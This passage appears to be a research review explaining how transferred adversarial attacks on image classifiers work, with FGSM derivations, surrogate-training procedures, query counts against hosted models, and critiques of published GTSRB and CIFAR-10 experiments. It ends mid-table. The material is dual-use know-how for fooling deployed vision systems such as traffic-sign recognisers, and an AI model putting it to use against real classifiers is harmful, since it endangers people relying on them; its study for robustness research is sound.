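# Transferred adversarial attacks on traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 classifiers: how much accuracy they remove

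## The attack, the two datasets and how damage is measured

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. Computing the alteration normally requires access to the classifier's internals. In a transferred attack, the attacker instead trains or downloads a different classifier, the surrogate, computes the alteration on that, and then submits the altered image to the classifier they want to fool, the target. An image that fools one network has a fair chance of fooling another. How much accuracy the target loses depends on the surrogate and its training data, the size of the alteration and the method used to compute it, and the target's defences. Many of the measurements use two public collections of small images, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals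 and vehicles.

### From a classifier's loss to a perturbation

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns a list of probabilities, one per class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. It computes these probabilities through layers of simple arithmetic that depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard account of training, in which the network receives many images with the right answers and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the error in the predictions. A common choice of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. For a picture of a stop sign, this loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "stop"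 a probability of 0.1.

The training algorithm adjusts the weights using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇L, has one entry for every pixel value. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 of these values because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

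Suppose now that the attacker may change no pixel value by more than some small amount ε. Write x for the image, η for the change, g for the entries of ∇L and n for the number of pixel values. For small changes the loss is close to a straight-line function of the pixels:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

No term in the sum affects any other, so the attacker can make each one as large as possible on its own. Where g is positive, that means raising the pixel value by the full ε, and where g is negative, lowering it by the full ε. The size of g drops out and only its sign matters. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

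x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L)

FGSM requires one gradient computation and one step. Some of the resulting pixel values will fall outside the valid range, and software can clip them to the nearest valid value. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes this option for one attack toolkit. Later methods, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps instead.

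Changes too small to notice can have a large effect because they add up across the image. If the entries of the gradient have an average size of m, the FGSM step raises the loss by about ε·m·n. The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, while n grows with the image. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument first for a purely linear model, with the model's weights in place of g.

Random noise of the same size changes the loss much less. If the attacker moves each pixel value up or down by ε at random, the effects on the loss mostly cancel. When the gradient entries are roughly equal in size, the typical change in the loss is about ε·m·√n, where m is the average size of an entry and n is the number of pixel values. For 3,072 values, this is about 55 times smaller than the attack's ε·m·n. A careful experiment therefore includes random noise of the same size as a control. Any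 classifier loses some accuracy on degraded images, so only the loss of accuracy beyond what noise causes can be attributed to the attack.

The straight-line approximation is exact for a linear model but not for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but that claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along a line from an image and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random ones. FGSM can still work without this explanation, since it only requires the loss to be higher at the end of the step than at the start.

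### What the attacker can see

Computing ∇L requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the target's weights can run FGSM on it directly, without a surrogate. This is usually called a white-box attack (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*). It serves as a baseline for transferred attacks, because the difference in damage between the two shows how much effectiveness an attacker loses without the target's weights.

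An attacker without the target's weights can rely on transfer alone. They collect labelled images of the same kind as the target's, train a surrogate on them (or find a trained one), use the surrogate to compute the perturbations, and submit the perturbed images to the target. The target's operator sees nothing before the attack. However, Papernot and colleagues point out that an outsider may not have enough labelled data, since the classifiers they considered took tens of thousands of labelled examples to train.

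Their own attacker has only a handful of images and relies on label queries, sending the target an image and getting back the predicted class without any probabilities. The attacker labels a small starting set this way, trains a surrogate on it, generates synthetic images, has the target label those too, and repeats. The resulting surrogate's class boundaries approximate the target's, but the attack takes a great many queries, which an operator can easily notice.

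Researchers use "black-box" both for attackers who rely only on transfer and for those who also query the target, so the term alone does not specify what an attacker had access to. Other black-box attacks search for a perturbation by repeatedly querying the target about a single image. They are a separate subject because they do not require transfer.

Gu and colleagues also distinguish attackers by goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer chosen beforehand. Making a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 80 is harder than making it classify the sign as anything other than a stop sign. Accuracy figures measure untargeted damage because they count all wrong answers equally.

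*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported both adversarial examples and their transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network on each. For every test image, they then computed roughly the smallest perturbation that fooled the first network. These perturbations barely transferred, as the second network misread 5.9% of the perturbed images, against 2.1% of the clean ones. When the perturbations were scaled up by more than half, it misread 43%, compared with 2.7% under random noise of equal strength.

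Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because their effect depends on the direction of the perturbation, and a direction that raises the loss does so over a broad region around the image. The attack can therefore work on a second network whose gradient only roughly agrees with the first one's. They also found that networks tend to make the same mistakes. When they tested a much simpler linear classifier on examples computed on a deep network, the two models chose the same wrong class in 84.6% of the cases where both erred.

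### GTSRB and CIFAR-10

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built GTSRB (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) from about ten hours of daytime video recorded from a car on German roads in 2010. The dataset has 43 classes of sign. A car captures a sign in 5 to 250 frames as it approaches, depending on its speed, and the team kept 30 evenly spaced frames of each physical sign. This gave 51,840 images of 1,728 signs. The test set has 12,630 of these images. The training set has 39,209 according to *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on traffic-sign classifiers, so the two sets total one image fewer than the original figure.

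GTSRB images range from 15×15 to 222×193 pixels according to Stallkamp and colleagues, though the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page gives an upper limit of 250×250. Neural networks generally need a fixed input size, so experimenters first rescale the images; *DARTS* uses 32×32. Attacks then usually perturb the rescaled image. The classes also vary in size, from close to 6% of the images for the most common to well under 1% for each of the rarest. Speed-limit signs together make up about a third of the images.

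Neighbouring frames of one sign can be nearly identical, so Stallkamp and colleagues kept all 30 frames of each sign on the same side of the split. This prevented a classifier from scoring well because it had seen almost the same picture in training. Splitting the training images at random, for example to give the surrogate and the target separate data, can put near-identical frames in both sets. The 12,630 test images also show only 421 different signs, so one sign can noticeably affect the error count. In the original competition, a single overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the winning system's errors.

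That winner, a committee of convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time), scored 99.46%. Human volunteers averaged 98.84% on the same images, and the best individual reached 99.22%. The top entry on the public leaderboard, the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*, scored 99.71%. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) obtained 99.9% with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network, and they regard the benchmark as saturated. Newer networks don't always score this high. *Task Matrices* (2025) reports 98.9% for a general-purpose vision transformer fine-tuned on the signs. Clean accuracy today ranges from about 99% to 99.9%. Guessing at random among the 43 classes gives 2.3%, and always naming the most frequent class gives roughly 6%.

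CIFAR-10 is more uniform than the traffic-sign data. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32×32 pixels. The test set has 1,000 images of each class, so guessing at random or always naming the same class gives 10% accuracy. The images are harder to classify than traffic signs because a sign has a flat, standardised design meant to be distinct from other signs, whereas "dog" covers many breeds and poses.

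Early convolutional networks on Krizhevsky's page reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at best. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports 97.7 to 98.4% for small transformers pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% for a linear classifier that takes its input from a pretrained network of seven billion parameters. The models attacked in experiments are often smaller and older than any of these and start from a lower clean accuracy, which affects how to interpret the damage.

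### Counting the damage

The most direct measure of damage is the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the target classifies correctly, and accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images that the target gets wrong, but they differ on which images to count. An invented example with 100 test images shows how much this choice can change the reported rate.

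| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong before the attack | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 42%, a drop of 38 points. The success rate over all 100 images is 58%, because the target gets 58 of them wrong after the attack, but this includes 18 images that it also misread before. Among the 80 images that the target first got right, the attack succeeds on 40, or 50%. The drop is 38 points and not 40 because the perturbation happened to correct the target's answers on the two images in the lower left corner.

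The survey by Gu and colleagues defines the "fooling rate" in two ways. Its glossary defines it as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies, which here is 58%. A later section counts only the adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate, and defines the rate as the percentage of those that also fool the target. If 75 of the 100 attacked images fooled the surrogate and the target misclassified 51 of those 75, the fooling rate would be 68%. The same attack on the same target can therefore be correctly reported as 38, 50, 58 or 68, depending on the measure used.

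The measures are easy to convert if the paper gives the clean accuracy. The drop equals the success rate over all images minus the target's clean error, here 58 − 20 = 38 points. Multiplying the success rate over images first classified correctly by the clean accuracy gives 50% of 80, or 40 points, which is 2 more than the drop because the attack accidentally corrects some images. For a target with 99.9% clean accuracy on GTSRB, the drop and both success rates agree to within about a tenth of a point. For a weak CIFAR-10 classifier they can differ widely, and an attack can look strong simply because the target was already inaccurate. The survey's conditional rate needs more care because it leaves out every image on which the attack failed against the surrogate, so it can be high even for an attack that rarely fools the surrogate.

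Random guessing, a useful reference point, would score about 2% on GTSRB and 10% on CIFAR-10. A strong attack can take accuracy below those levels, down to zero, because an adversarial perturbation pushes the image away from its correct class. An attack can remove at most the whole clean accuracy, so a drop of 75 points removes a larger share of the accuracy of a target that started at 80% than of one that started at 99%.

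Sampling error limits how precisely one can compare results. When accuracy under attack is near 50%, 10,000 independent test images give a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point either way. The same calculation for GTSRB's 12,630 images gives slightly less than a point, but those images are not independent. If the 30 frames of each sign were always all classified correctly or all misclassified, the effective sample would be 421 signs and the margin nearly five points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, since the competition winner misread only half the frames of that overexposed right-of-way sign. A difference of two or three points between two attacks on GTSRB is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

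### Units of ε

The limit ε appears on two scales. Ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and machine-learning software usually divides by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An ε of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale is therefore 25.5/255, and an ε of 0.3 is 76.5/255. The usual limit in CIFAR-10 research, 8/255, is about 0.031. Hence an attack at 0.1 has more than three times the room of one at 8/255, and an attack at 0.3 almost ten times. A mid-grey value of 128 can move to anywhere between 120 and 136 under a limit of 8/255. Under 0.3 it can move from about 52 to about 204, or most of the way from black to white. (A saved 8-bit file can't hold half a level, so 25.5 becomes 25 or 26 in practice.)

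A few papers use neither scale. Many networks take inputs that the experimenter has shifted and rescaled, and an ε measured on those inputs is not a fraction of the pixel range. In the original FGSM paper, for example, Goodfellow and colleagues report that an ε of 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had the network's weights. They note in a footnote that their preprocessing left the data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their 0.1 is therefore not equivalent to 25.5/255, and their result is not comparable with later results at that size.

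## One simple attack run on both datasets

Kingery and Bunting ran the same attack on a traffic-sign classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Adversarial Computer Vision*, an undated Virginia Tech report that cites software versions from 2018. The attack used FGSM with one surrogate and no label queries, which is about as simple as a transferred attack can be. It reduced the traffic-sign classifier's accuracy from 85% to 57% and the CIFAR-10 classifier's from 83% to 12%.

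### The procedure

Kingery and Bunting built both the victim's target model and the attacker's surrogate. They split each dataset into a large part for the target and a smaller part for the surrogate, chose a different network for each model, and trained both to the highest test accuracy they could reach. They then ran FGSM on the surrogate to alter some images from the surrogate's part of the data, and gave the altered images to the target.

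For the traffic signs, Kingery and Bunting evened out the contrast of every image, cropped it to the centre and resized it to 48×48 pixels. The target was VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. They took a version already trained on other images and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on the signs. The surrogate was their own smaller convolutional network, with 8 layers of weights. The two networks reached 96% and 97% accuracy on their respective test images. They then made 100 adversarial examples at an ε of 0.1 with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library.

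For CIFAR-10 the target was a wide ResNet. In a ResNet each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train, and the wide version has fewer but broader layers. The target was trained on all 50,000 official training images. The surrogate was VGG-16 again, this time without the earlier training, and was trained on 7,000 of the 10,000 official test images. Both networks were tested on the other 3,000. The attack used the CleverHans software with ε set to 0.3.

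| | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | VGG-16, fine-tuned | Wide ResNet |
| Images set aside for the target | 39,208 | 50,000 |
| Surrogate | 8-layer convolutional network | VGG-16, not pretrained |
| Images set aside for the surrogate | 12,629 | 7,000 |
| Image size | 48×48 | 32×32 |
| ε | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Images attacked | 100 | Not reported |
| Surrogate accuracy, before and after | 100%, 13% | Not reported |
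| Target accuracy, before and after | 85%, 57% | 83%, 12% |
| Accuracy drop | 28 points | 71 points |
| Share of clean accuracy lost | 33% | 86% |

Two details of the attack remain unclear. Kingery and Bunting do not state the pixel scale, but it is very likely 0 to 1, because a change of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 255 could hardly have lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 87 points. They also describe, as background, a stronger variant that repeats the FGSM step at its full size, which would let the total change exceed ε, but they mention only FGSM for the experiments.

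The attacker in this set-up never contacts the target but has the advantage of a surrogate trained on the same collection of images, with the same classes and, for the signs, the same preprocessing. Kingery and Bunting acknowledge that a realistic attacker would probably not know what data the target was trained on. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists many transfer studies in which the surrogate and the target share training data, class labels or both, and argues that this makes transfer look stronger than it is.

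### How precise the results are

The traffic-sign figures come from 100 images. The target classified 57 of them correctly under attack, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the range for its accuracy is roughly 47% to 67%. The range would be wider if several of the images show the same physical sign.

The margin of error on the drop needs a separate calculation because both scores come from the same images. The target misread 15 of them before the attack and 43 after it. The attack could have caused anywhere from 28 new errors, if it corrected none of the original 15, to 43, if it corrected them all. Kingery and Bunting do not report which images changed, so the margin of error on the 28-point drop could be anywhere from 9 to 14 points. For the same reason, the success rate among images that the target first got right could be anywhere from 33% to 51%.

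Even in the worst case, chance alone is a poor explanation for the drop. McNemar's test, which Stallkamp and colleagues used to compare entries in the original GTSRB competition, counts only the images that one set of answers gets right and the other gets wrong. If the attack had no real effect, it should turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. A split of 43 to 15 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand, and a split of 28 to 0 far less often.

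The choice of images also affects how well attacks transfer. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) attacked 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They found that the transfer rate could differ by up to 12.5% depending on which 1,000 photographs were drawn, and Kingery and Bunting used only a tenth as many signs.

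FGSM removed 87 points of accuracy on the surrogate and 28 on the target, about a third as much, with the same altered signs. In one successful transfer among the 100 signs, the target classified the original as a 100 km/h speed limit with complete confidence and the altered version as 120 km/h with 98% confidence. A person would still read the altered sign as 100. Classifiers also make this kind of mistake without an attacker. Stallkamp and colleagues found that most methods confuse speed-limit signs mainly with one another.

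The CIFAR-10 target's 12% accuracy under attack is close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The attack removed 71 of the 73 points by which the target had exceeded random guessing, or 97%. Whether the remaining 2-point difference is meaningful depends on the number of images. With 3,000 images, the margin of error would be about 1 point, so the target would still be slightly better than guessing. With 100, the margin would be about 6 points, too large to distinguish the target's accuracy from guessing.

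However, a score near chance doesn't show that the perturbation was well aimed, because images too degraded to recognise would also bring a classifier down to about 10%. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) warn in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* that images can saturate when ε is too large, and that accuracy then tends towards chance. An ε of 0.3 is large enough for this to be a concern, and Kingery and Bunting did not test random noise of the same size.

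### Are CIFAR-10 classifiers more fragile?

The gap between 57% and 12% is far too wide to be sampling error, even if both figures rest on only 100 images. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't attribute the gap to the datasets or conclude that CIFAR-10 classifiers are more fragile than traffic-sign classifiers.

The most obvious difference is ε, which was three times as large for CIFAR-10. Setting out the results by dataset and ε shows the problem:

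| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 57% | Not measured |
| CIFAR-10 | Not measured | 12% |

Kingery and Bunting used a different ε for each dataset, so their results can't separate the effect of the dataset from the effect of ε. Their traffic-sign target misclassified 43% of the altered images at an ε of 0.1, and their CIFAR-10 target misclassified 88% at 0.3. Papernot and colleagues offer a rough substitute for the missing traffic-sign result at 0.3, where a GTSRB target misclassified between 64% and 69% of their adversarial examples. That is about halfway between Kingery and Bunting's two figures, which suggests that the larger ε accounts for a good part of the gap. This inference is tentative because Papernot and colleagues used other networks and trained their surrogates with label queries.

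The two experiments also used different networks. The traffic-sign experiment used a small surrogate and a much deeper, pretrained target, while the CIFAR-10 experiment used VGG-16 as the surrogate and a wide ResNet as the target. Attacks transfer better between some pairs of networks than others, so the two experiments can't separate the effect of the networks from the effect of the images.

The surrogates' data are hard to compare even by size. The traffic-sign surrogate had 12,629 images available and the CIFAR-10 surrogate had 7,000, but the traffic-sign images probably show only about 421 signs, while the CIFAR-10 images are mostly separate photographs. The traffic-sign surrogate therefore had far less variety to learn from, and it had to learn 43 classes instead of 10.

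Image size also complicates the comparison. A 48×48 sign image has more than twice as many pixel values as a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image. By the straight-line estimate, this strengthens FGSM, which may have partly offset the smaller ε used on the signs. The size of this effect depends on the average size of the gradient entries, which also changes with resolution.

Finally, neither target was a good classifier of its kind. In *Region-Wise Attack* (2019), a study of physical attacks, ordinary classifiers reached 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on GTSRB. Kingery and Bunting's wide ResNet reached 83% on CIFAR-10, below the 89% of the best early convolutional networks. Kunhardt and colleagues got about 80% from another ResNet trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of the training images. Kingery and Bunting may also have left out augmentation, but they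 don't describe their training in enough detail to tell.

Better-matched experiments give mixed results. *Region-Wise Attack* includes a white-box method that succeeded at nearly the same rate on both datasets, fooling the classifier on 93.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 92.3% of traffic signs. However, that attack had access to the target's weights, and success rates this high leave little room for a difference to show.

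Kunhardt and colleagues, however, found that the dataset can affect how much accuracy an attack removes. They used white-box FGSM to compare CIFAR-10 with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained three network designs on both datasets, 20 times each, with the same settings and initial weights, and attacked them at the same values of ε. With all three designs, the MNIST networks kept a larger share of their accuracy, except in one comparison after a single pass through the training data. A real difference between CIFAR-10 and traffic signs is therefore quite possible, but Kingery and Bunting's experiment can't detect it.

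### Why the traffic-sign target scored 96% and then 85%

Before any attack, the traffic-sign target scored 96% on its own test images but only 85% on the 100 unaltered signs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A classifier that is right 96% of the time should misread about 4 images in 100, and it would misread 15 or more in only about one in 100,000 samples of 100 independent images.

The 100 signs were not especially hard either, since the surrogate classified all of them correctly. That is a little suspicious, because a surrogate with 97% accuracy would classify 100 random unseen images perfectly only about one time in twenty. Kingery and Bunting probably used images from the surrogate's training set, or kept only those it classified correctly. If they chose easy images, the target should have done better on them than usual, not worse.

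Judging by the sizes of the split, the target's images were very probably GTSRB's official training set, and the surrogate's were the official test set. Kingery and Bunting set aside 39,208 images for the target and 12,629 for the surrogate, each one fewer than the corresponding official set contains. This happens when someone takes the last number in a list that starts at zero as the list's length. A BYU-Idaho guide to the dataset confirms that the test files are numbered from 00000 to 12629.

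If so, the two scores measure different things. To get a test score for the target, Kingery and Bunting had to hold back some of the official training images. They don't explain how they chose them, but the easy way is to pick at random. The training set contains 30 frames of each sign, so if they held back a random fifth, the target would have trained on about 23 of the other 29 frames of the sign in each test image. A score of 96% would mostly show that the target recognised signs it had already seen. The 100 signs for the attack came from the surrogate's part, and the Institut für Neuroinformatik states that each real-world sign occurs only once in the dataset. The target would therefore not have seen those signs before, and 85% would be the more realistic measure of its accuracy.

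This is an inference from the split sizes, but the effect is well known. Stallkamp and colleagues raised the same doubt about two earlier traffic-sign studies, where it was unclear whether the training and test images shared signs. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) reports an object detector that scored 80.0 out of 100 on validation images from a random split but only 61.5 on a separate test set. When the split kept related images together, the validation score fell to 70.0, while the test score rose only to 62.5. Near-duplicates can thus inflate a score by ten points, about the size of the gap here.

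Other possible causes are that the images reached the target in a slightly different format during the attack, or that the 100 images included many frames of a few signs that were hard for the target to classify. Kingery and Bunting could have checked by measuring the target's accuracy on all 12,629 of the surrogate's images.

An accuracy of 85% is poor for GTSRB. In the original competition, Stallkamp and colleagues' simplest baseline, a linear classifier using hand-designed image features, scored between 92% and 96% on the official test set. A classifier this weak may also be easier to attack, because many images probably lie close to a class boundary, where a small change is enough to alter the prediction. Similarly, Ozbulak and colleagues found that simple noise or a contrast change was enough to make at least one of their seven networks misread about half of the photographs, and that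 adversarial examples made from those photographs transferred much more often than examples made from the others. The 28-point drop is therefore not a safe estimate for a traffic-sign classifier that starts at 99%.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The easiest improvement is to fill in the two empty cells of the table above. The networks are already trained, so this only requires running FGSM on the signs at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, using a few thousand images per run and random noise of the same size for comparison. The results would show how much of the gap is due to ε. Separating the effect of the dataset from that of the network would still require new training.

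A full experiment would use the same two designs, say VGG-16 and a wide ResNet, on both datasets. Each design would serve as surrogate against itself and the other, giving four pairs per dataset. All images would be 32×32, and every network would be trained from scratch. If CIFAR-10 targets lost more accuracy with all four pairs at the same ε, the choice of network could not explain the difference. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) takes a similar approach to transfer in general, varying the data source, network design and class balance between surrogate and target.

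The target's training images, the surrogate's training images and the attacked images should come from three separate groups of physical signs, so that no network is shown near-copies of images it was trained on. Using only ten of the traffic-sign classes, with equal numbers of images in each, would make chance accuracy 10% on both datasets. The surrogates could then train on equal numbers of images, but the traffic-sign images would still be less varied, because several frames show the same sign. A second round could limit the CIFAR-10 surrogate to as many different photographs as there are physical signs, to test whether variety matters.

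The results also depend on chance, because networks of the same design come out differently when they start from different random weights. Repeating everything 20 times, as Kunhardt and colleagues did, would mean training 160 networks, which is manageable at this image size.

The values of ε should run from small to large. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends 4/255 as the main test for untargeted transfer, because at that size visible damage to the image is less likely to explain a success. It also counts only images that every classifier gets right before the attack. Kunhardt and colleagues handle unequal starting points differently, by averaging accuracy over the whole range of ε and dividing by clean accuracy:

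R = (1 / (f(0) · ε_max)) · ∫ f(ε) dε, with the integral running from 0 to ε_max

Here f(ε) is the accuracy under attack at size ε, and f(0) is the clean accuracy. An R of 1 means the attack did not reduce accuracy, and an R near 0 means it removed almost all of the target's accuracy at almost every size. If the accuracy of Kingery and Bunting's traffic-sign target fell in a straight line from 85% to 57%, its R between 0 and 0.1 would be 0.84. Their CIFAR-10 target has no comparable figure because they tested it only at 0.3. Kunhardt and colleagues caution that R can mislead when chance accuracy differs between the datasets, which is another reason to use ten classes for both.

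If CIFAR-10 targets were still more fragile, the cause could be the images or the task of telling the classes apart. Kunhardt and colleagues separated these by blending each handwritten digit half and half with a CIFAR-10 photograph. They trained some networks to name the digit in the blended picture and others to name the object. The digit networks were generally more robust, although both groups were given the same kind of picture. The same test would work with traffic signs in place of digits.

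## What data the attacker trains the surrogate on

Kingery and Bunting's attacker had thousands of labelled images from the same dataset as the target. A real attacker may have only a few images, may have collected them elsewhere, and may have no labels except those the target returns when queried. Any of these limits could weaken the attack, but experiments often vary two at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

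### Growing a training set from a few images

Papernot and colleagues devised an algorithm for an attacker who starts with very few images but can query the target for labels. It works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of images of the kind the target classifies, and choose a network design for the surrogate.
2. Send the images to the target and record the class it assigns to each.
3. Train the surrogate from scratch on the images and these labels.
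4. Make one new image from every image in the set, and add the new images to the set.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The new image in step 4 is a slightly altered copy of an existing image x:

x_new = x + λ · sign(J_c(x))

Here c is the class that the target assigned to x. J is the surrogate's Jacobian, a table of how fast each class's probability changes as each pixel value increases, and J_c(x) is its row for class c. The step size λ was 0.1 in most of the experiments. The attacker can compute J because they know the surrogate's weights, so they need the target only for labels.

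This step is closely related to FGSM. If the loss is the negative log of the probability of class c, it rises exactly when that probability falls, so sign(J_c) is the opposite of sign(∇L). A positive λ therefore gives an FGSM step in reverse, which makes the surrogate more confident in class c. A negative λ gives an ordinary FGSM example against the surrogate, and the target's label for that example helps correct the surrogate's class boundaries.

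Papernot and colleagues found that the surrogate matched the target more closely when they switched the sign of λ every few rounds. On the MNIST digits, it agreed with the target on 89.28% of test images after nine rounds, compared with 78.01% for a fixed sign. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the valid range, where software clips them. They also tried using random noise to choose query images, but the surrogates failed to learn from those images.

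### Five hundred traffic signs

To test the algorithm on GTSRB, Papernot and colleagues trained a small convolutional network as the target, using 35,000 of the official training images at 32×32 pixels. They took the surrogates' starting images from the official test set and ran six rounds. Two surrogates that started from 1,000 images reached 71.42% accuracy, while a third that started from 500 reached 60.12%.

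These surrogates are very poor traffic-sign classifiers, but the attack still worked. When Papernot and colleagues used FGSM on the surrogates with ε = 0.3, the target misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered images, and the surrogates misclassified nearly all of them.

The accuracy drop is unknown because Papernot and colleagues do not report the target's clean accuracy on GTSRB. If the target misread 5% of the unaltered signs, the drop would be 59 to 64 points. The size of the perturbation is also uncertain. They shifted the pixel values to a mean of zero and divided them by their standard deviation, but do not say whether ε applies before or after this step. If it applies afterwards and the standard deviation was a quarter of the pixel range, an ε of 0.3 would be 0.075 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 19/255. This uncertainty makes the result a less reliable substitute for the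 traffic-sign measurement at 0.3 that is missing from Kingery and Bunting's experiment.

The surrogates' starting images and the attacked images both came from the test set, which contains images of only 421 physical signs. The surrogates had therefore probably trained on other frames of many of the attacked signs. This advantage is realistic, since an attacker who wants to alter a particular sign can photograph it first.

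### How many queries the attack takes

The set doubles in every round, and images from earlier rounds keep their labels. The total number of label queries is therefore the size of the final set, which Papernot and colleagues give as

n · 2^ρ

where n is the number of starting images and ρ the number of rounds. For GTSRB with six rounds, this gives 32,000 queries from 500 images and 64,000 from 1,000. (Their pseudocode stops one doubling earlier, which would halve both totals, but their own count for an MNIST attack follows the formula.)

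The larger total exceeds the 51,840 images in all of GTSRB and is nearly twice the number the target trained on. At one query per second, that many queries would take almost 18 hours. The attacker therefore needs very few images of their own, but about as many labels as someone training a traffic-sign classifier the normal way.

The later rounds may not be worth the extra queries. In an MNIST attack that started from 150 test images, the last two of six rounds used three quarters of the queries but raised the surrogate's accuracy only from 80.36% to 81.20%.

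Papernot and colleagues also reduced the number of queries by making new images from only a random sample of the set after the first few rounds. If the first σ rounds run normally and each later round adds κ new images, the total becomes

n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

With sampling at their settings of σ = 3 and κ = 400, the larger GTSRB attack would need 9,200 queries instead of 64,000, but they tried sampling only on MNIST. Against targets hosted by Amazon and Google, sampling combined with the alternating sign cut the queries from 6,400 to 2,000. The share of altered images that the target misclassified fell only from 96.78% to 95.68% for Amazon, but from 97.17% to 91.57% for Google.

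### Whether a more accurate surrogate gives a stronger attack

Two of the three GTSRB surrogates had the same network design but started from different numbers of images. The one that started from 500 was 11 points less accurate, yet its adversarial examples fooled the target about as often or more often. Papernot and colleagues conclude that surrogate accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated.

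This is weak evidence because it comes from three surrogates with only two levels of accuracy. The smaller starting set may also have been more varied than its size suggests. If the test files are in random order, the first 1,000 images show about 386 different signs and the first 500 show about 296, so halving the number of images would have removed less than a quarter of the signs.

In their own MNIST results, accuracy and transfer had a correlation of about 0.88 across nine surrogates with different designs. This probably reflects how closely each surrogate's design resembled the target's, so it probably doesn't contradict the conclusion. The most accurate surrogate had exactly the target's design, and three of the four least accurate ones had no convolutional layers. Among the other five, the relationship disappears. The surrogate that transferred best of these, at 65.95%, was the second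 least accurate, and the one that transferred worst, at 61.17%, was the second most accurate.

More recently, *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) did find a link between surrogate accuracy and attack success. It trained surrogates on pictures from image generators, in experiments on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. As the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 200,000, surrogate accuracy rose from 84.22% to 87.8%, and the attack success rate from 68.79% to 99.32%. But an accuracy gain of less than four points is unlikely to explain a 30-point gain in attack success. The additional queries could have improved both.

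An attacker can't tell how well an attack will transfer just by measuring the surrogate's accuracy on their own clean images. Transfer depends on whether changing an image along the surrogate's gradient also makes the target misclassify it, and even a mediocre classifier can have a gradient that works for this.

### How much of CIFAR-10 the attacker has

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, measured how the damage grows with the amount of data the attacker has. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, a 56-layer ResNet with a clean accuracy of 92.78%. Their attackers had 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's training images. Each attacker trained a small convolutional surrogate with Papernot and colleagues' algorithm, querying the target for labels. The published version gives the perturbation limit ε as 0.05, or about 13/255.

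The table gives the share of attacked images that the target still classified correctly. The momentum attack takes many small gradient steps, each of which partly continues in the direction of the steps before it.

| Share of training set | Images | Momentum attack | FGSM | PGD | Approximate accuracy drop, momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
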